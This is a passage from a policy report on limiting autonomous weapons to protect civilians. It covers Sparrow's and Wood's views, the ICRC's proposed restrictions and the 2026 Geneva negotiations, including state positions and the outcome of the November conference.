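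If enemy vehicles are mixed with civilian ones in the same proportion everywhere, tighter limits also reduce the number of targets by a factor of 65, so the weapon's precision does not improve. Limits improve precision only when the commander has information that the weapon lacks, for example that the enemy has parked its tanks in one valley and the villagers have left. The short duration then keeps that information from going out of date. Limits on use therefore move part of the work of sparing civilians from the machine to the people who plan the attack.

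An army can also try to clear an area of civilians by warning them to leave. Sparrow lists this among the possible conditions for autonomous targeting but calls it more controversial than fighting underwater or in the air. The law still protects civilians who are too old, ill or frightened to leave, and they are the people a commander is most likely to overlook after declaring the area empty.

### Sparrow's concession

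Even Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian objects, and that it is fairly simple to tell military systems from civilian ones in air combat, attacks on air defences and fire against enemy artillery. He extends this to tanks and, with more hesitation, to ships, as long as the fighting stays within a distinct area. He writes that it "simply looks false" to claim that machines will never be able to distinguish military from non-military targets in these settings, and he adds that they might even do it better than people.

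He cautions that some towns have an old tank in a playground for children to climb on, and that a foreign warship may be passing through the enemy's waters. He also warns that a ship whose guns are destroyed, or whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. Restricting the area does little to solve this problem, because the ship's status depends on its condition rather than its surroundings.

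Sparrow also doesn't think it is enough for a weapon to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He argues that someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot justify this by pointing out that others kill three. He therefore rejects Arkin's standard, under which a weapon is acceptable once it outperforms human troops. Anyone whose main concern is how many civilians survive will find that standard hard to dismiss, and Sparrow admits that whether the standard is right depends on one's moral theory.

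He still favours prohibiting autonomous weapons, because he thinks killing people without a human decision about each of them fails to respect their humanity, even if the machines never make a mistake. On accuracy, he and Wood largely agree about tanks and submarines.

### Fixed rules or case by case

The ICRC wants to write such limits into a treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For all remaining autonomous weapons, it would limit:

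- the targets, to objects that are military by nature
- the duration, the area and the scale of the operation
- the situations of use, to those without civilians or civilian objects

It would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, or where necessary, a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

Armies already observe many of these limits, but they used landmines with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also cites blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had used them widely, as a reason to act early.

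Wood would leave more to the commander, who has to judge each use by its setting. A fixed rule will sometimes forbid the less harmful option. For example, an autonomous missile that homes in on a radar might endanger one farmhouse, while the alternative is an artillery barrage that endangers ten. A treaty that allowed autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present would, if read literally, rule out the missile.

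Fixed rules work better when a commander lacks the information that Wood's approach requires. Nobody can sensibly weigh a weapon's risk to civilians without knowing roughly how often it strikes them, which is the figure testing is least able to supply. A ban on targeting people would also reduce the number of cases in which the weapon has to interpret surrender, wounds or direct participation in hostilities. Some would remain, since tanks have crews who can surrender.

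A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would significantly limit armies at war today. Infantry are among the main targets on the front line in Ukraine, and the ban would have made the reported test near Bakhmut illegal. Governments that expect to fight an enemy who ignores the ban have an obvious reason to resist it.

### The Geneva negotiations in 2026

States have argued over these proposals mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the UN convention on conventional weapons. Its mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft the substance of an agreement without settling whether the result would be a treaty. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on states to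 complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, contained limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of engagements. These limits are close to some of the ICRC's proposals. The draft was provisional, and nothing would count as agreed until everything was.

The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, and the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary. The report affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. It also contains measures to reduce risk from development through use, based on a requirement that people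 can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons but is milder.

The report defines the weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this could cover a separate sensor that only sends data to a weapon, in which case states might have to include the sensor in their legal reviews. That would help protect civilians, because a distant camera that fails to show a crowd can do as much harm as a fault in the missile. However, Sari doubts that the drafters intended the definition to be this broad.

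Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below expectations, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Even the phrase about human judgment can be read in more than one way. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece had preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding agreement.

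The main military powers differ in how much regulation they want. At the preparatory meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans, and held that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China supported developing rules within the convention under a mandate everyone could accept. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support and build on the law of armed conflict, but did not call for a treaty. At the November conference, the United States and Russia both opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist.

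Many other governments want to go further. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a legally binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a large majority is not enough.

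On November 21, 2026, the conference agreed to start developing international rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

The drafters of the rules will have to choose between general wording and specific limits. A state could argue that a weapon searching a town for six hours is under "control and human judgment" because a commander chose the town and the duration. That argument would not work against a rule that keeps autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present.
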